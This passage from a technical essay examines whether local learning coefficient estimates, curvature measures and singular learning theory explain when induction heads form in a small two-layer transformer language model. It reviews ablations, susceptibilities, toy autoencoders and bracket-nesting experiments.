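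When Wang and Murfet retrained the model without the reward for predicting induction patterns, the average susceptibilities for those patterns almost vanished. With extra reward, the susceptibilities rose earlier and more steeply but ended at a similar level. These interventions show that susceptibilities respond to the development of induction itself, not just to training time.

The maps also revealed a new group of tokens, made up of spaces and line breaks that follow a run of other spaces. These split off from the other tokens between LM1 and the end of LM3, and by the end of training their position on the map depended on the run's length. The model seems to track the number of spaces, perhaps using many heads, but *Embryology of a Language Model* doesn't explain how. The small vocabulary probably contributes, because it leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

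### What researchers had to know first

For all of these measures, researchers have to choose which parts of the model to study and which data to use, and they need existing knowledge to interpret patterns in the results.

| Measure | What researchers choose | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-refined LLC | A set of weights, such as one head | One number for that part of the model |
| Data-refined LLC | A dataset or a reference model | One number for that source of text |
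| Susceptibility | Parts of the model, and datasets or tokens | One number for each combination |

Hoogland and colleagues had already used attention scores to identify the four heads in the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues chose code because they knew it contains many repeats. Baker and colleagues used principal component analysis without labels, but they needed a list of known heads to recognise the circuit. They also had to define induction patterns, and counted only repeated pairs in which the second token follows the first at most about 5% of the time in the training data.

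Recovering the induction circuit therefore mainly tests the measures, and they pass. The new findings are the delay between heads 1:7 and 1:6, the bias of 1:6 towards code, the cooperation between multigram heads, and the tracking of spaces. Wang and colleagues confirmed the first three with ablations or related tests, but the mechanism behind the fourth is still unknown.

Applying the same approach to larger models is possible but expensive, because each head needs its own sampling run. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on one checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, which has 384 heads. Measuring 29 checkpoints, as they did for the small model, would cost about $145,000 at that price, though they expect to reduce the cost by sampling fewer heads.

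Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied susceptibilities to a Pythia model with 14 million weights and found 510 interpretable groups of tokens, such as sentence openings and brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the groups matched features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The groups also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This suggests that susceptibilities remain informative in larger models, but the evidence concerns what trained models contain, not when their induction heads form.

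## What does the LLC add to behaviour, attention patterns and curvature?

Refined LLCs and susceptibilities are most useful to researchers who already know which heads and texts to examine. Estimating the LLC of the whole model requires less prior knowledge, because it uses only the weights, some training data and the sampler's settings. One way to judge what it adds is to ask how much a researcher could have worked out about the induction heads from just one kind of evidence about the two-layer model's training run.

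### One kind of evidence at a time

From the test loss alone, the answer is very little. Dividing the changes that Hoogland and colleagues report for each stage by the stage's length in log time gives these average slopes:

| Stage | Test loss (nats per unit of log time) | Estimated LLC (per unit of log time) |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 | −0.62 | +11.4 |
| LM3 | −0.67 | −5.9 |
| LM4 | −0.58 | +12.4 |
| LM5 | −0.32 | +1.6 |

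The loss fell at nearly the same rate through LM2, LM3 and LM4, while the estimated LLC rose, fell and rose again. This comparison slightly favours the LLC, because the stages are defined from the LLC curve and a stage average can hide a short bump in the loss like the one that follows LM3. Still, few people would identify step 8,500 as important from the loss curve alone.

The ICL score is much more informative about LM4. It shows the model starting to gain more from its context, and roughly when the increase stops. It doesn't show how the model gains more, since any use of context can change the score.

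Prefix matching directly identifies heads 1:6 and 1:7 as induction heads and shows when they form. But researchers knew to measure it only because Elhage and colleagues had already found this attention pattern by reverse-engineering small models.

Composition scores give the earliest sign, but they also rise early for some head pairs outside the induction circuit. The model has 64 pairs of first-layer and second-layer heads, and without the attention scores, a researcher wouldn't know which pair's curve to watch.

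Wang and colleagues also ablated heads throughout training. At each checkpoint, they replaced one head's output with zeros, its average over the dataset, or its output on an unrelated text, and measured how much the loss rose (the ablation score). Head 1:7 stands out because its score climbs in LM4, the same stage in which the two previous-token heads become more important. The curve for 1:6 is less distinct, although its shape differs from those of the multigram heads.

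Head 0:0 stands out most under ablation, but it has nothing to do with induction. For much of training, removing it hurt the model far more than removing the other first-layer multigram heads did. A researcher who had only the ablations would probably have started with this head.

| Evidence | What a researcher must know first | Boundaries it shows | What it identifies | Work at each checkpoint |
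|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Nothing | None clearly | General improvement | Forward passes on 512 texts |
| ICL score | That use of context matters | Start and end of LM4, roughly | Better use of context, by any mechanism | Forward passes on 100,000 texts |
| Attention scores | The two attention patterns | Start of LM4; a gradual rise through LM3 | Individual heads | Forward passes on 10,000 short sequences per score |
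| K-composition | Which pairs of heads matter | A change of slope near the start of LM4 | Links between heads | A few matrix products |
| Ablations | Which parts to remove | A rise for some heads in LM4 | Parts the model relies on | Forward passes for each head |
| Hessian trace | Nothing about the mechanism | LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 | A change in curvature | 50 Hessian-vector products |
| LLC | Nothing about the mechanism | All four, by definition | A change in how the loss responds to perturbed weights | 4,000 gradient steps |

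Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to place the boundaries, so its score in that column is perfect by definition and is not evidence in its favour. If another measure lacks one of these boundaries, it disagrees with the LLC, and we need other evidence to decide which is the better guide.

### What the LLC can do without a hypothesis

Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures, which researchers design for a particular task, often after working out how a similar model solves it. The same procedure for estimating the LLC works on a model with a different architecture, different data and no known circuit.

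The linear regression model studied by Hoogland and colleagues is the best example of what the LLC adds. Its first two stage boundaries are easy to see in the loss. After that, the loss falls by only 0.07 in the third stage and 0.05 in the fourth, while the estimated LLC goes through two long falls. They looked for matching changes in the model and found that many weights in its final normalisation layer were going to zero. By the end, the model read its prediction from only a handful of directions in the residual stream. Over the same stages, it got worse at learning from sequences with unusually large inputs.

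The collapse is a real structural change that the loss curve would have given no reason to look for. It also offers an explanation for the falling LLC, since the outputs no longer depend on many of the weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall, but they didn't test this by preventing the collapse and checking whether the LLC still fell.

The evidence from the language model is not quite as strong. Hoogland and colleagues interpreted LM3 and LM4 using only scores that earlier researchers had designed for induction, so they knew what they were likely to find.

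The LLC curve splits stage LM5 further in three of the five training runs, but nobody knows what the splits mean. The model does keep changing during this stage. The ablation score of head 0:0 settles down to a level similar to its neighbours' only in LM5, and the composition of head 0:5 with the second layer drops sharply. Researchers found both changes by looking at single heads, and there is no agreement on where either appears on the whole-model LLC curve.

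Like the LLC, the Hessian trace works without a hypothesis, and so does Olsson and colleagues' principal component analysis of per-token losses. The latter needs only forward passes, so it is the obvious low-compute baseline for the LLC to improve on.

### What the curve costs

Each LLC estimate takes 4,000 gradient steps, so estimating the LLC at a dozen checkpoints takes about as much compute as all 50,000 steps of training. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU hours to estimate the full LLC curve and about 6 to train the model.

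They reduced this a lot for the additional training runs by using fewer chains, which took about 2 TPU hours per run. (TPUs are Google's AI chips, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

Measures designed for induction need far less computation than the LLC. Prefix matching uses about 1.3 million tokens per checkpoint. An LLC estimate uses about 410 million and also needs gradients, which roughly triple the work per token, so it takes something like 1,000 times as much computation. The gap is smaller for the ICL score because Hoogland and colleagues averaged it over 100,000 texts, but an LLC estimate still takes about 12 times as much computation.

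The gap in compute between LLC estimation and training should narrow for longer runs. Hoogland and colleagues expect each estimate to need about the same number of samples as models grow, and the number of checkpoints can grow with the logarithm of training time. But a curve with few checkpoints could easily miss a stage as short as LM3.

### Curvature shows the same starting point

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For this model it has about 11 trillion entries, but estimating its trace doesn't require writing them out. If $v$ is a random vector whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$, then

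$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\mathbb{E}\left[v^{\top}Hv\right],$$

because the product of two different entries of $v$ averages to zero, while each entry squared is 1. Software can compute $Hv$ directly for a few times the cost of a gradient. Wang and colleagues averaged over 50 such vectors at each checkpoint.

In the language model, the Hessian trace, like the LLC, shows the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4. Induction heads start to form at the LM3–LM4 boundary, at step 8,500, so a researcher could have found this boundary from curvature without the LLC.

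The trace doesn't distinguish LM2 from LM3, so the boundary between them would be the clearest evidence from the middle of training that the LLC adds something. But that boundary is also one of the least certain, because it is the top of a small and unreliable dip in the LLC.

The two measures also differ after LM4, when the LLC nearly stops rising but the Hessian trace keeps increasing. The induction heads have largely formed by then, so the LLC curve tracks their formation better in this period.

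Hoogland and colleagues report that curvature failed much worse in the linear regression model, where Hessian-based measures missed three of four boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together until about step 20,000, when curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising. Both then fell for a while, and at about step 120,000 curvature began to rise again. Citing this result as evidence about induction heads in the language model would be a mistake.

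Wang and colleagues also overstate their results when they summarise their appendices, writing that the LLC "consistently outperforms" the alternatives. They are more measured in the detailed discussion, where they describe the Hessian trace as less stable and harder to interpret than the LLC, but easier to tune, and treat it as independent support for the LLC results.

That support has some value because a bug or an unlucky choice of sampler settings is unlikely to affect both methods in the same way. The trace uses second derivatives at one point in weight space, while the LLC estimate uses losses and first derivatives at thousands of nearby points. But the two could still agree simply because the LLC estimate partly measures curvature.

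Hoogland and colleagues correctly argue that the LLC scales better than the full Hessian, whose size grows with the square of the number of weights, but the Hessian's trace can be estimated without computing the full matrix. Wang and colleagues describe the trace and the LLC as needing comparable amounts of compute. With their settings, the trace appears to need less, since 50 Hessian-vector products should take less compute than the 800 gradient steps they used for an LLC estimate.

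### Fisher information, rank and single heads

Wang and colleagues tried two other measures of curvature. The first was the trace of the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_w}\left[\nabla\ln p_w(x)\,\nabla\ln p_w(x)^{\top}\right],$$

where $x$ is a text that the model itself generates. This matrix describes how quickly the model's predictions change as its weights change. It equals the Hessian that the loss would have if the model's own output were the training data. Unlike the Hessian, it never has negative curvature, which makes it easier to interpret in the middle of training.

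The Fisher trace followed much the same curve as the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because each checkpoint needed newly generated text. Wang and colleagues saw no reason to study the Fisher trace further.

The second was the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with nonzero curvature. In theory this is closer to the LLC than the trace is, because each curved direction contributes exactly 1/2 and the others can't contribute less than zero:

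$$\lambda\ge\tfrac12\,\mathrm{rank}(H).$$

Hardly any curvature is exactly zero, so counting directions requires a threshold, and the curvatures had no obvious gap in which to place one. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 500 and another that varied with the largest curvature. The two thresholds gave different curves, neither curve showed the stages clearly, and Wang and colleagues called the results inconclusive. A threshold of 500 is also about 100 times the curvature at which a direction starts to contribute substantially to Hoogland and colleagues' LLC estimates. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether an accurate count of directions would show the stages.

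Curvature can also be measured for one head at a time, but the LLC is more informative. The Hessian trace for head 1:7 peaks later than the traces for the other second-layer heads, but the curve for 1:6 could be mistaken for that of a multigram head. The 1:6 curve also has two peaks, and Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the second was a real event or noise. On code, the traces were too noisy to use.

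Ablation and curvature both clearly distinguish head 1:7 from the others, but not 1:6, while the refined LLC curves group these two induction heads together and separate them from the other six. This is the clearest case in which an LLC estimate gives more information about induction heads than other general-purpose measures. Prefix matching identifies the same two heads with far less compute, but it requires knowing which attention pattern to look for.

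None of these measures is best for every head. Ablation shows more clearly than the refined LLC that head 0:0 was unusual for much of training. By the end of training, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the refined LLC, the Hessian trace and scores from the third kind of ablation rank the heads similarly.

### Is an LLC estimate more than Fisher information?

At practical settings, an LLC estimate responds to curvature. In a study published in November 2026, Ji and colleagues tested whether it also contains other information, using bracket matching rather than induction in Pythia 1B. They first intervened on heads and MLP layers to find which ones performed the task, without using any geometry, and identified a circuit of 26 components. They then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and MLP layers at 154 checkpoints.

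Their loss $K$ was the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. Suppose random Gaussian changes of typical size $r$ perturb one component's weights. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[K]\approx r^2A+r^4B.$$

$A$ is half the Fisher trace, and $B$ measures how the loss departs from a parabola. Odd powers of $r$ cancel because each perturbation is as likely as its opposite. When sampling only weakly favours low loss, the LLC estimate is $n\beta$ times this average. Fisher information therefore leaves about $r^2B/A$ of the estimate unexplained, and this fraction quadruples when the perturbations double in size.

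Ji and colleagues required the perturbed model to stay close to the original, with a divergence of at most 0.02 nats and a change in loss of at most 0.1 nats. Within those limits, even with a strong preference for low loss, Fisher information typically left 0.03% of the estimate unexplained, and in 90% of cases it left less than about 0.3%. Larger perturbations raised the unexplained share to as much as 44%, for one MLP layer at step 2,000, but they changed the model's predictions too much to count as local.

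The LLC estimate is still not equivalent to the Fisher trace. If the loss is quadratic, the estimate is close to a count of the directions with curvature above a crossover value, while the trace adds up the curvatures. The crossover is 4.6 in the settings used for the two-layer model. Ten directions with curvature 10 have the same trace as a single direction with curvature 100, but the ten contribute 3.4 to the LLC estimate and the single one contributes 0.5. The LLC curve could therefore dip in LM3 without a corresponding change in the trace, even if both measured only curvature.

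The difference between counting and adding also affected how well each measure tracked a component's importance. Between neighbouring checkpoints, Ji and colleagues compared the change in each measure with the change in the effect of removing the component. As a control, they repeated the comparison using the typical effect across the whole model.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the typical effect |
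|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of steep directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlations are medians after adjusting for overall loss, weight scale and training step. The Fisher trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares, while the count is more specific to the component. The third measure has by far the strongest correlation, but it is nearly an ablation itself, since scaling an output down slightly is a weaker form of removing it.

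The count has a weakness that matters for induction heads. Among the 26 components of the bracket circuit, its correlation was only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for all the others. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a component that already works becomes more important by acting more strongly along the same directions, which raises the trace but not the count. Something similar might explain why the two-layer model's Hessian trace keeps rising after LM4 while its LLC levels off. If so, an LLC curve would be better evidence that a circuit has formed than that it is getting stronger.

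Ji and colleagues also ran the ordinary sampler, whose chains move much further. They compared its LLC estimates with how well a linear probe could predict the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the residual stream. Across training, the typical correlation between the two was 0.71, or 0.59 after removing the effect of time. The correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.05. Two curves that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated, and dating an event depends on the changes between checkpoints.

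That is a reason for caution about the two-layer model, but it doesn't settle the question, because Ji and colleagues studied one model and one artificial task and didn't measure induction. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

Their finding about Fisher information may not carry over either, because the samples behind Hoogland and colleagues' curve are not local in this sense. The gap between the sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss grew by about 2.7 nats over training, 27 times the change that Ji and colleagues allowed. Wang and colleagues report curvatures of up to about 5,000 in this model, though this figure may be too high because they used only three texts for that part of their analysis. In a quadratic valley, the sampler would overshoot at a curvature of about 180. If the chains still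 stayed stable, the loss in the steepest directions probably stops rising quadratically quite close to the checkpoint, and the samples reach beyond that point.

The two-layer model's LLC curve therefore probably reflects how the loss behaves at a moderate distance from the checkpoint, which curvature at the checkpoint would not measure.

It should be possible to separate the two by using the model's Fisher spectrum to calculate the estimate that a purely quadratic loss would give at each checkpoint, then comparing it with the sampled curve. Ji and colleagues did this kind of calculation for MLP layers with ten times as many weights as the whole two-layer model. If the calculated curve also dipped in LM3 and rose in LM4, curvature would be enough to explain both stages.

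### A fair test

Researchers have mostly matched LLC boundaries to events they already knew about, so it is hard to judge how much evidence a match provides. If four boundaries were placed at random on a logarithmic time axis from step 100 to step 50,000, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least one would land within 10% of step 8,500.

Changing when induction heads form, and checking whether the boundary moves with them, would be more informative than more runs of the same kind. If induction heads always form at about the same step, any curve that reliably bends there will match them, whatever the reason for the bend. Wang and Murfet's reweighting of the loss can make induction heads form earlier or almost prevent them. If the LLC still dipped and rose at the usual steps in a model without induction heads, the boundary at step 8,500 would have to mark something else.

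The harder test is to predict a change that nobody knows about yet. One group would fix the sampler settings, smoothing and tolerance in advance, then use only the LLC curve of a new model to predict when something will change and when nothing will. A second group would make the same predictions from the loss, the Hessian trace and the principal components of the token losses. Both groups would write down their predictions before anyone computed targeted scores or examined the model's internals.

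Wang and colleagues used refined LLCs to predict that head 1:6, a known induction head, specialises in code. This is the closest anyone has come to using the LLC to predict when an unknown structure will form.

The splits in LM5, which no known score explains, would take little extra compute to investigate because the training runs already exist. The estimates are noisy that late in training, so the first step would be to repeat them with new sampling seeds and check whether the splits remain.

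## Does singular learning theory explain why induction heads form when they do?

The LLC could help detect that induction heads are forming without explaining why they form. An earlier version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which is a stronger claim. The published title replaces "Drives" with "and".

Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch abruptly from simpler to more accurate solutions as it sees more data, and it gives a formula for when this happens. If training a transformer works in a similar way, the formula might explain when induction heads form.

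### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights, rather than a single setting. It starts with a distribution called the prior and updates it as data arrive. After $n$ examples, the updated distribution, called the posterior, gives each setting $w$ a probability proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the prior and $\ell_n$ is the average loss on the examples.

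To find how much of the posterior lies near a particular solution, integrate this quantity over a neighbourhood of the solution. Minus the logarithm of the result is the free energy:

$$F=-\ln\int e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

A lower free energy means a higher probability. If the free energies of two neighbourhoods differ by 3, the one with the lower value is about 20 times as probable.

Let $L$ be the lowest loss in the neighbourhood and $\lambda$ the LLC at that point. The volume of weights whose loss exceeds $L$ by about $s$ is roughly proportional to $s^{\lambda-1}$, so the integral is roughly proportional to

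$$e^{-nL}\int_0^\infty s^{\lambda-1}e^{-ns}\,ds\;\propto\;e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n.$$

The formula holds for large $n$ and leaves out a constant and a term that grows even more slowly than $\ln n$.

Now compare two solutions, one of which has a loss lower by $\Delta L$ but an LLC higher by $\Delta\lambda$. Its advantage in accuracy, $n\,\Delta L$, grows in proportion to the number of examples, while its penalty, $\Delta\lambda\ln n$, grows much more slowly. It wins once

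$$\frac{n}{\ln n}>\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

For example, if the LLCs differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the ratio on the right is 1,000 and the crossover comes at about 9,100 examples. The switch is fairly abrupt. At 9,000 examples the simpler solution is still about three times as probable, but by 10,000 the more accurate solution is about 2,700 times as probable.

Watanabe calls a series of these switches the singular learning process, and this idea inspired Hoogland and colleagues' method for finding stage boundaries.

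### The crossover for LM4

During LM4, the stage in which induction heads form, the test loss fell by 0.40 nats and the estimated LLC rose by 8.62. Putting these numbers into the formula is a useful illustration, though Hoogland and colleagues don't do it and there are good reasons not to.

The ratio is 21.6, which puts the crossover at about 100 sequences, the number the model trains on in a single step. A Bayesian learner with these numbers would prefer the solution with induction heads almost from the start, but the real model had seen 850,000 sequences by step 8,500, when the heads began to form. Counting each predicted token as an example, instead of each sequence, would make the mismatch about a thousand times larger.

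The figure of 100 also provides very little information about induction heads. Because the average sampled loss hardly changed in LM4, the estimate rose by about 0.40 times the estimator's multiplier, 21.7, and dividing that rise by 0.40 gives back the multiplier. The multiplier is $100/\ln 100$, where 100 is the sampler's batch size, so solving for the crossover recovers the batch size. With batches of 1,000 and a sampled loss that again stayed level, the same calculation would have given a crossover at 1,000.

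For the formula to give a crossover at 850,000 sequences with the same difference in loss, the LLC would have to rise by about 25,000, nearly 3,000 times the estimated rise. A rise that large isn't impossible, since the four heads in the induction circuit have about 131,000 weights, which could add up to about 66,000 to the LLC at 1/2 per weight, but the true rise is unknown.

### Why the mismatch doesn't refute the theory

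The calculation uses LLC estimates that nobody has calibrated against true values for this model. The sampler's settings also give the loss about as much weight as a Bayesian learner would after 22 examples. The sampler therefore measures the loss landscape at a very coarse scale and may miss small differences that would matter after 850,000 examples.

The formula also compares two minima, but the checkpoints at steps 8,500 and 17,000 aren't minima, since the loss was still falling at both. The differences between them include everything the model learned in LM4, not only induction.

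A more basic problem is that training isn't Bayesian sampling. A posterior covers all settings of the weights, so its probability can shift from one solution to a distant one without passing through the weights in between. Gradient descent has to move between them in small steps, so a solution can be better by any measure and still take a long time to reach, as in the clamping experiments on induction heads.

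The free energy formula doesn't include batch size, so if $n$ were simply the number of examples seen so far, the crossover would come after the same number of examples at any batch size. But Aoyama and colleagues found that when they doubled the batch size, induction heads needed about 55% more tokens to start forming. The formula can't explain this without a further theory of how gradient descent uses its examples.

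The free energy formula doesn't currently predict when induction heads form. Singular learning theory may still correctly describe which solutions are available and which of them a Bayesian learner would prefer.

### A toy model in which the formula works

The best evidence for the analogy comes from a much smaller network. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied an autoencoder trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and reconstruct them. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents inputs as arrows in the plane, and in its main solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The 5-gon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while the 6-gon represents all six.

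| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The 6-gon has three more fixed parameters than the 5-gon, two for the sixth arrow and one for its bias, and each of these parameters adds 1/2 to the LLC.

The simple formula puts the crossover at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior, which makes large weights less probable and therefore disfavors the 6-gon. This raises their prediction to 601. When they sampled from the posterior for datasets of different sizes, it switched from 5-gons to 6-gons between 600 and 700 examples.

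This is a success for the theory, because the LLCs were calculated exactly and not fitted to the result. It also shows that the constant can matter. In the two-layer language model, nobody knows how large the constant is, and gradient descent doesn't have a prior in the same sense.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent. The loss plateaued at levels that matched the known polygon solutions, then dropped to lower ones, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. The same solutions therefore matter for both the posterior and ordinary training.

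The timing doesn't carry over in the same way. The networks in these runs moved from one solution to another even though $n$ was fixed at 1,000 examples. And although the 6-gon has a higher posterior probability than the 5-gon at that $n$, Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that the switch may have a low probability at each step.

They therefore propose a more limited link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that when training moves from one solution to another, the posterior would make the same switch at some number of examples $n$. The reverse need not be true. Of the eight kinds of transition they saw in training, their analysis supports a Bayesian counterpart for six. It is inconclusive for the other two because their counterparts would occur at values of $n$ too low for the formula to be reliable.

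Murfet, who worked on both the toy model and the language model, has argued in an online comment that for large enough $n$, the only real obstacle to a transition having a Bayesian counterpart is that the LLC should be higher after the transition than before. Researchers can check this by estimating the LLC before and after. LM4 meets this condition if we trust the estimates and treat the start and end of the stage as solutions. But so do LM1, LM2 and LM5, because the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose in those stages too. Meeting the condition is therefore weak evidence, and it has no bearing on when the transition should happen during training.

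### A Bayesian theory of the previous-token head

More recently, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (June 2026) applied Bayesian methods to part of the induction circuit itself. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, they analysed a network with one layer and one attention head, whose task is to output the preceding token at every position. They call the result a copy head, but it does the job of a previous-token head, not the copying step of an induction head.

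Instead of comparing solutions by their LLCs, they calculate how probable each attention pattern is, adding up over all the weights that could produce it. This becomes manageable because the symmetry of the task leaves only two patterns that matter, attention spread evenly over the sequence and attention to the previous token. With ordinary softmax attention, every pattern they need to consider is a mixture,

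$$A=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{even}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{previous}},$$

so a single number $\alpha$ describes it.

The free energy, as a function of $\alpha$, has two minima, one close to even attention and the other close to attending only to the previous token. The first is lower when there are few training sequences, but the second becomes lower at about 300 sequences. The most probable value of $\alpha$ then jumps from the first minimum to the second. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. When Lavie and colleagues replaced softmax with linear attention, the head first learned to attend evenly and then moved gradually towards the previous token.

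Networks trained with Adam and weights sampled with SGLD both agreed closely with the theory's predictions. With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the predicted pattern. The theory also predicted how the transition would move when the sequence length or the vocabulary changed. For long sequences of length $L$, the amount of data needed grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$.

This is better evidence about attention than the polygons, because it shows that Bayesian competition between two patterns can produce a sudden change in one part of the circuit, and that ordinary training can reach the same answer. It doesn't test the free energy formula, because the theory doesn't use the LLC. The theory relies instead on approximations that are accurate for very wide networks with strong regularisation.

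The transition also depends on the size of the training set, not on training time, since each point on Lavie and colleagues' curves is a different network trained on a different number of sequences. Their result predicts how much data is needed for previous-token attention to be the best solution, but not how many steps a network needs to find it.

This affects how to read their conclusion that the transition gives no warning. In the two-layer language model, previous-token scores rise gradually through LM3 and LM4, and K-composition starts to rise earlier. A sudden jump between separately trained networks is compatible with these gradual changes and doesn't rule out warning signs within a single run.

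Lavie and colleagues also train the head directly to output the previous token, which a language model never has to do. Their tokens are random, so previous-token attention can't help with common phrases. Their model has no second layer to read the head's output. They name a two-layer model as the natural next step, partly because the second layer could change the type of transition.

### The fall in LM3

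In the usual picture, the loss falls and the LLC rises. During LM3, however, both fell, the loss by 0.18 nats and the estimated LLC by 1.57. If the model at the end of LM3 is both more accurate and simpler than at the start, the free energy formula prefers it by

$$0.18\,n+1.57\ln n,$$

which is positive for any $n$ above 1. There is no crossover. A Bayesian learner would have preferred the later solution from the beginning, unless the constant terms favoured the earlier one.

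The dip in LM3 is small and doesn't appear in every run, so by itself it isn't a serious problem for the theory. But the much larger falls in Hoogland and colleagues' linear regression model also happen while the loss is decreasing. The toy autoencoder doesn't help explain these falls, because the estimated LLC rose in every transition Chen and colleagues saw in training.

The free energy formula gives a reason to prefer the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, but it doesn't explain why the model would reach the more complex one first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that differences between gradient descent and Bayesian inference may explain this. For example, gradient descent might find a more complex solution first because it is easier to reach, and simplify it later. This would fit the evidence that first-layer heads lose some of the simple sequences they had stored. Hoogland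 and colleagues call a full theory of these stages an open problem, and note that theories in which networks learn steadily more complex functions don't account for them either.

### What would show that degeneracy is a cause?

The new title fits the paper's evidence better. Hoogland and colleagues described their findings as "preliminary evidence of a fundamental link" even in the version with "drives" in its title, and they call the evidence suggestive in the abstract of the published version. They say that establishing a causal link is beyond the scope of their work. Doing so would require, among other things, a better theory of how Bayesian learning relates to gradient descent.

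At least three explanations fit the LLC curve. Degeneracy could affect which solutions training finds and when. Learning an induction circuit could change the LLC as a side effect. Or the data and the architecture could determine both when the circuit forms and how the LLC changes.

Wang and Murfet's retraining of the language model doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Removing the reward for induction takes away most of the difference in loss, so the free energy formula predicts that the heads shouldn't form. Increasing the reward should make the crossover happen earlier. Both predictions are in the right direction, but almost any theory of learning would predict the same, because the reweighting also changes the gradients that build the circuit.

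A second experiment in the same paper comes closer because it targets the LLC directly. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using training data that a model could classify perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. The difference in loss between the two rules is therefore zero, so the formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Sequences with equal counts but wrong nesting show which rule a model has learned.

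They added examples that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, which both rules reject. This raised the estimated LLC of models that checked the nesting but hardly changed it for models that counted. When they trained 100 new models on this data, all of them learned to count. Average accuracy on the revealing sequences fell from 31% to 0.4%.

Another set of examples was meant to raise the LLC of the counting models, but it lowered the LLC of all models, most of all those that checked nesting. Accuracy then rose to 50%. So in both cases, training moved towards the rule whose relative LLC had fallen.

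This supports the idea that the LLC can predict which of two equally accurate solutions training will find. It doesn't isolate degeneracy as the cause, because the added examples also changed the gradients. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis. The experiment also concerns which solution training finds, not how long it takes to find it.

Researchers could test the formula on induction heads by training copies of the two-layer model to convergence, each on a fixed dataset of a different size, and finding the smallest dataset that produces the heads. They could then compare its size with the one the formula predicts from the losses and LLCs of converged models with and without induction heads. This would avoid confusing examples with training steps and follow the design that worked for the autoencoder and the copy head.

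To test whether the LLC affects when induction heads form, an experiment would have to change the LLC of the induction solution without changing its other advantages. One could construct two training sets on which induction heads reduce the loss by the same amount and the early gradients match as nearly as possible, but the heads have different LLCs once formed. If degeneracy affects the timing, the heads should form later on the dataset where their LLC is higher. If they form at the same step on both, the gradients are probably enough to explain the timing. Matching the gradients would be difficult because they change as the model learns, but if they differed, a delay could come from either the gradients or the LLC.
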